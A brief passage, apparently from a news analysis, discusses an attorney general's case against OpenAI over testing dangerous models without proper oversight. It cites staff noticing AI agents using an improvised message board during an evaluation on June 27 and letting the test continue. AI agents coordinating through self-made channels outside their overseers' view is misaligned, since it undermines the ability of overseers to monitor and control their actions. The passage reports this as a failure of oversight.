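The cause doesn't depend on the number of incidents either. The attorney general blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's staff noticed agents using an improvised message board on June 27 and let the evaluation continue. The staff missed a warning, regardless of whether an archive files that day under an earlier incident or as the start of this one.
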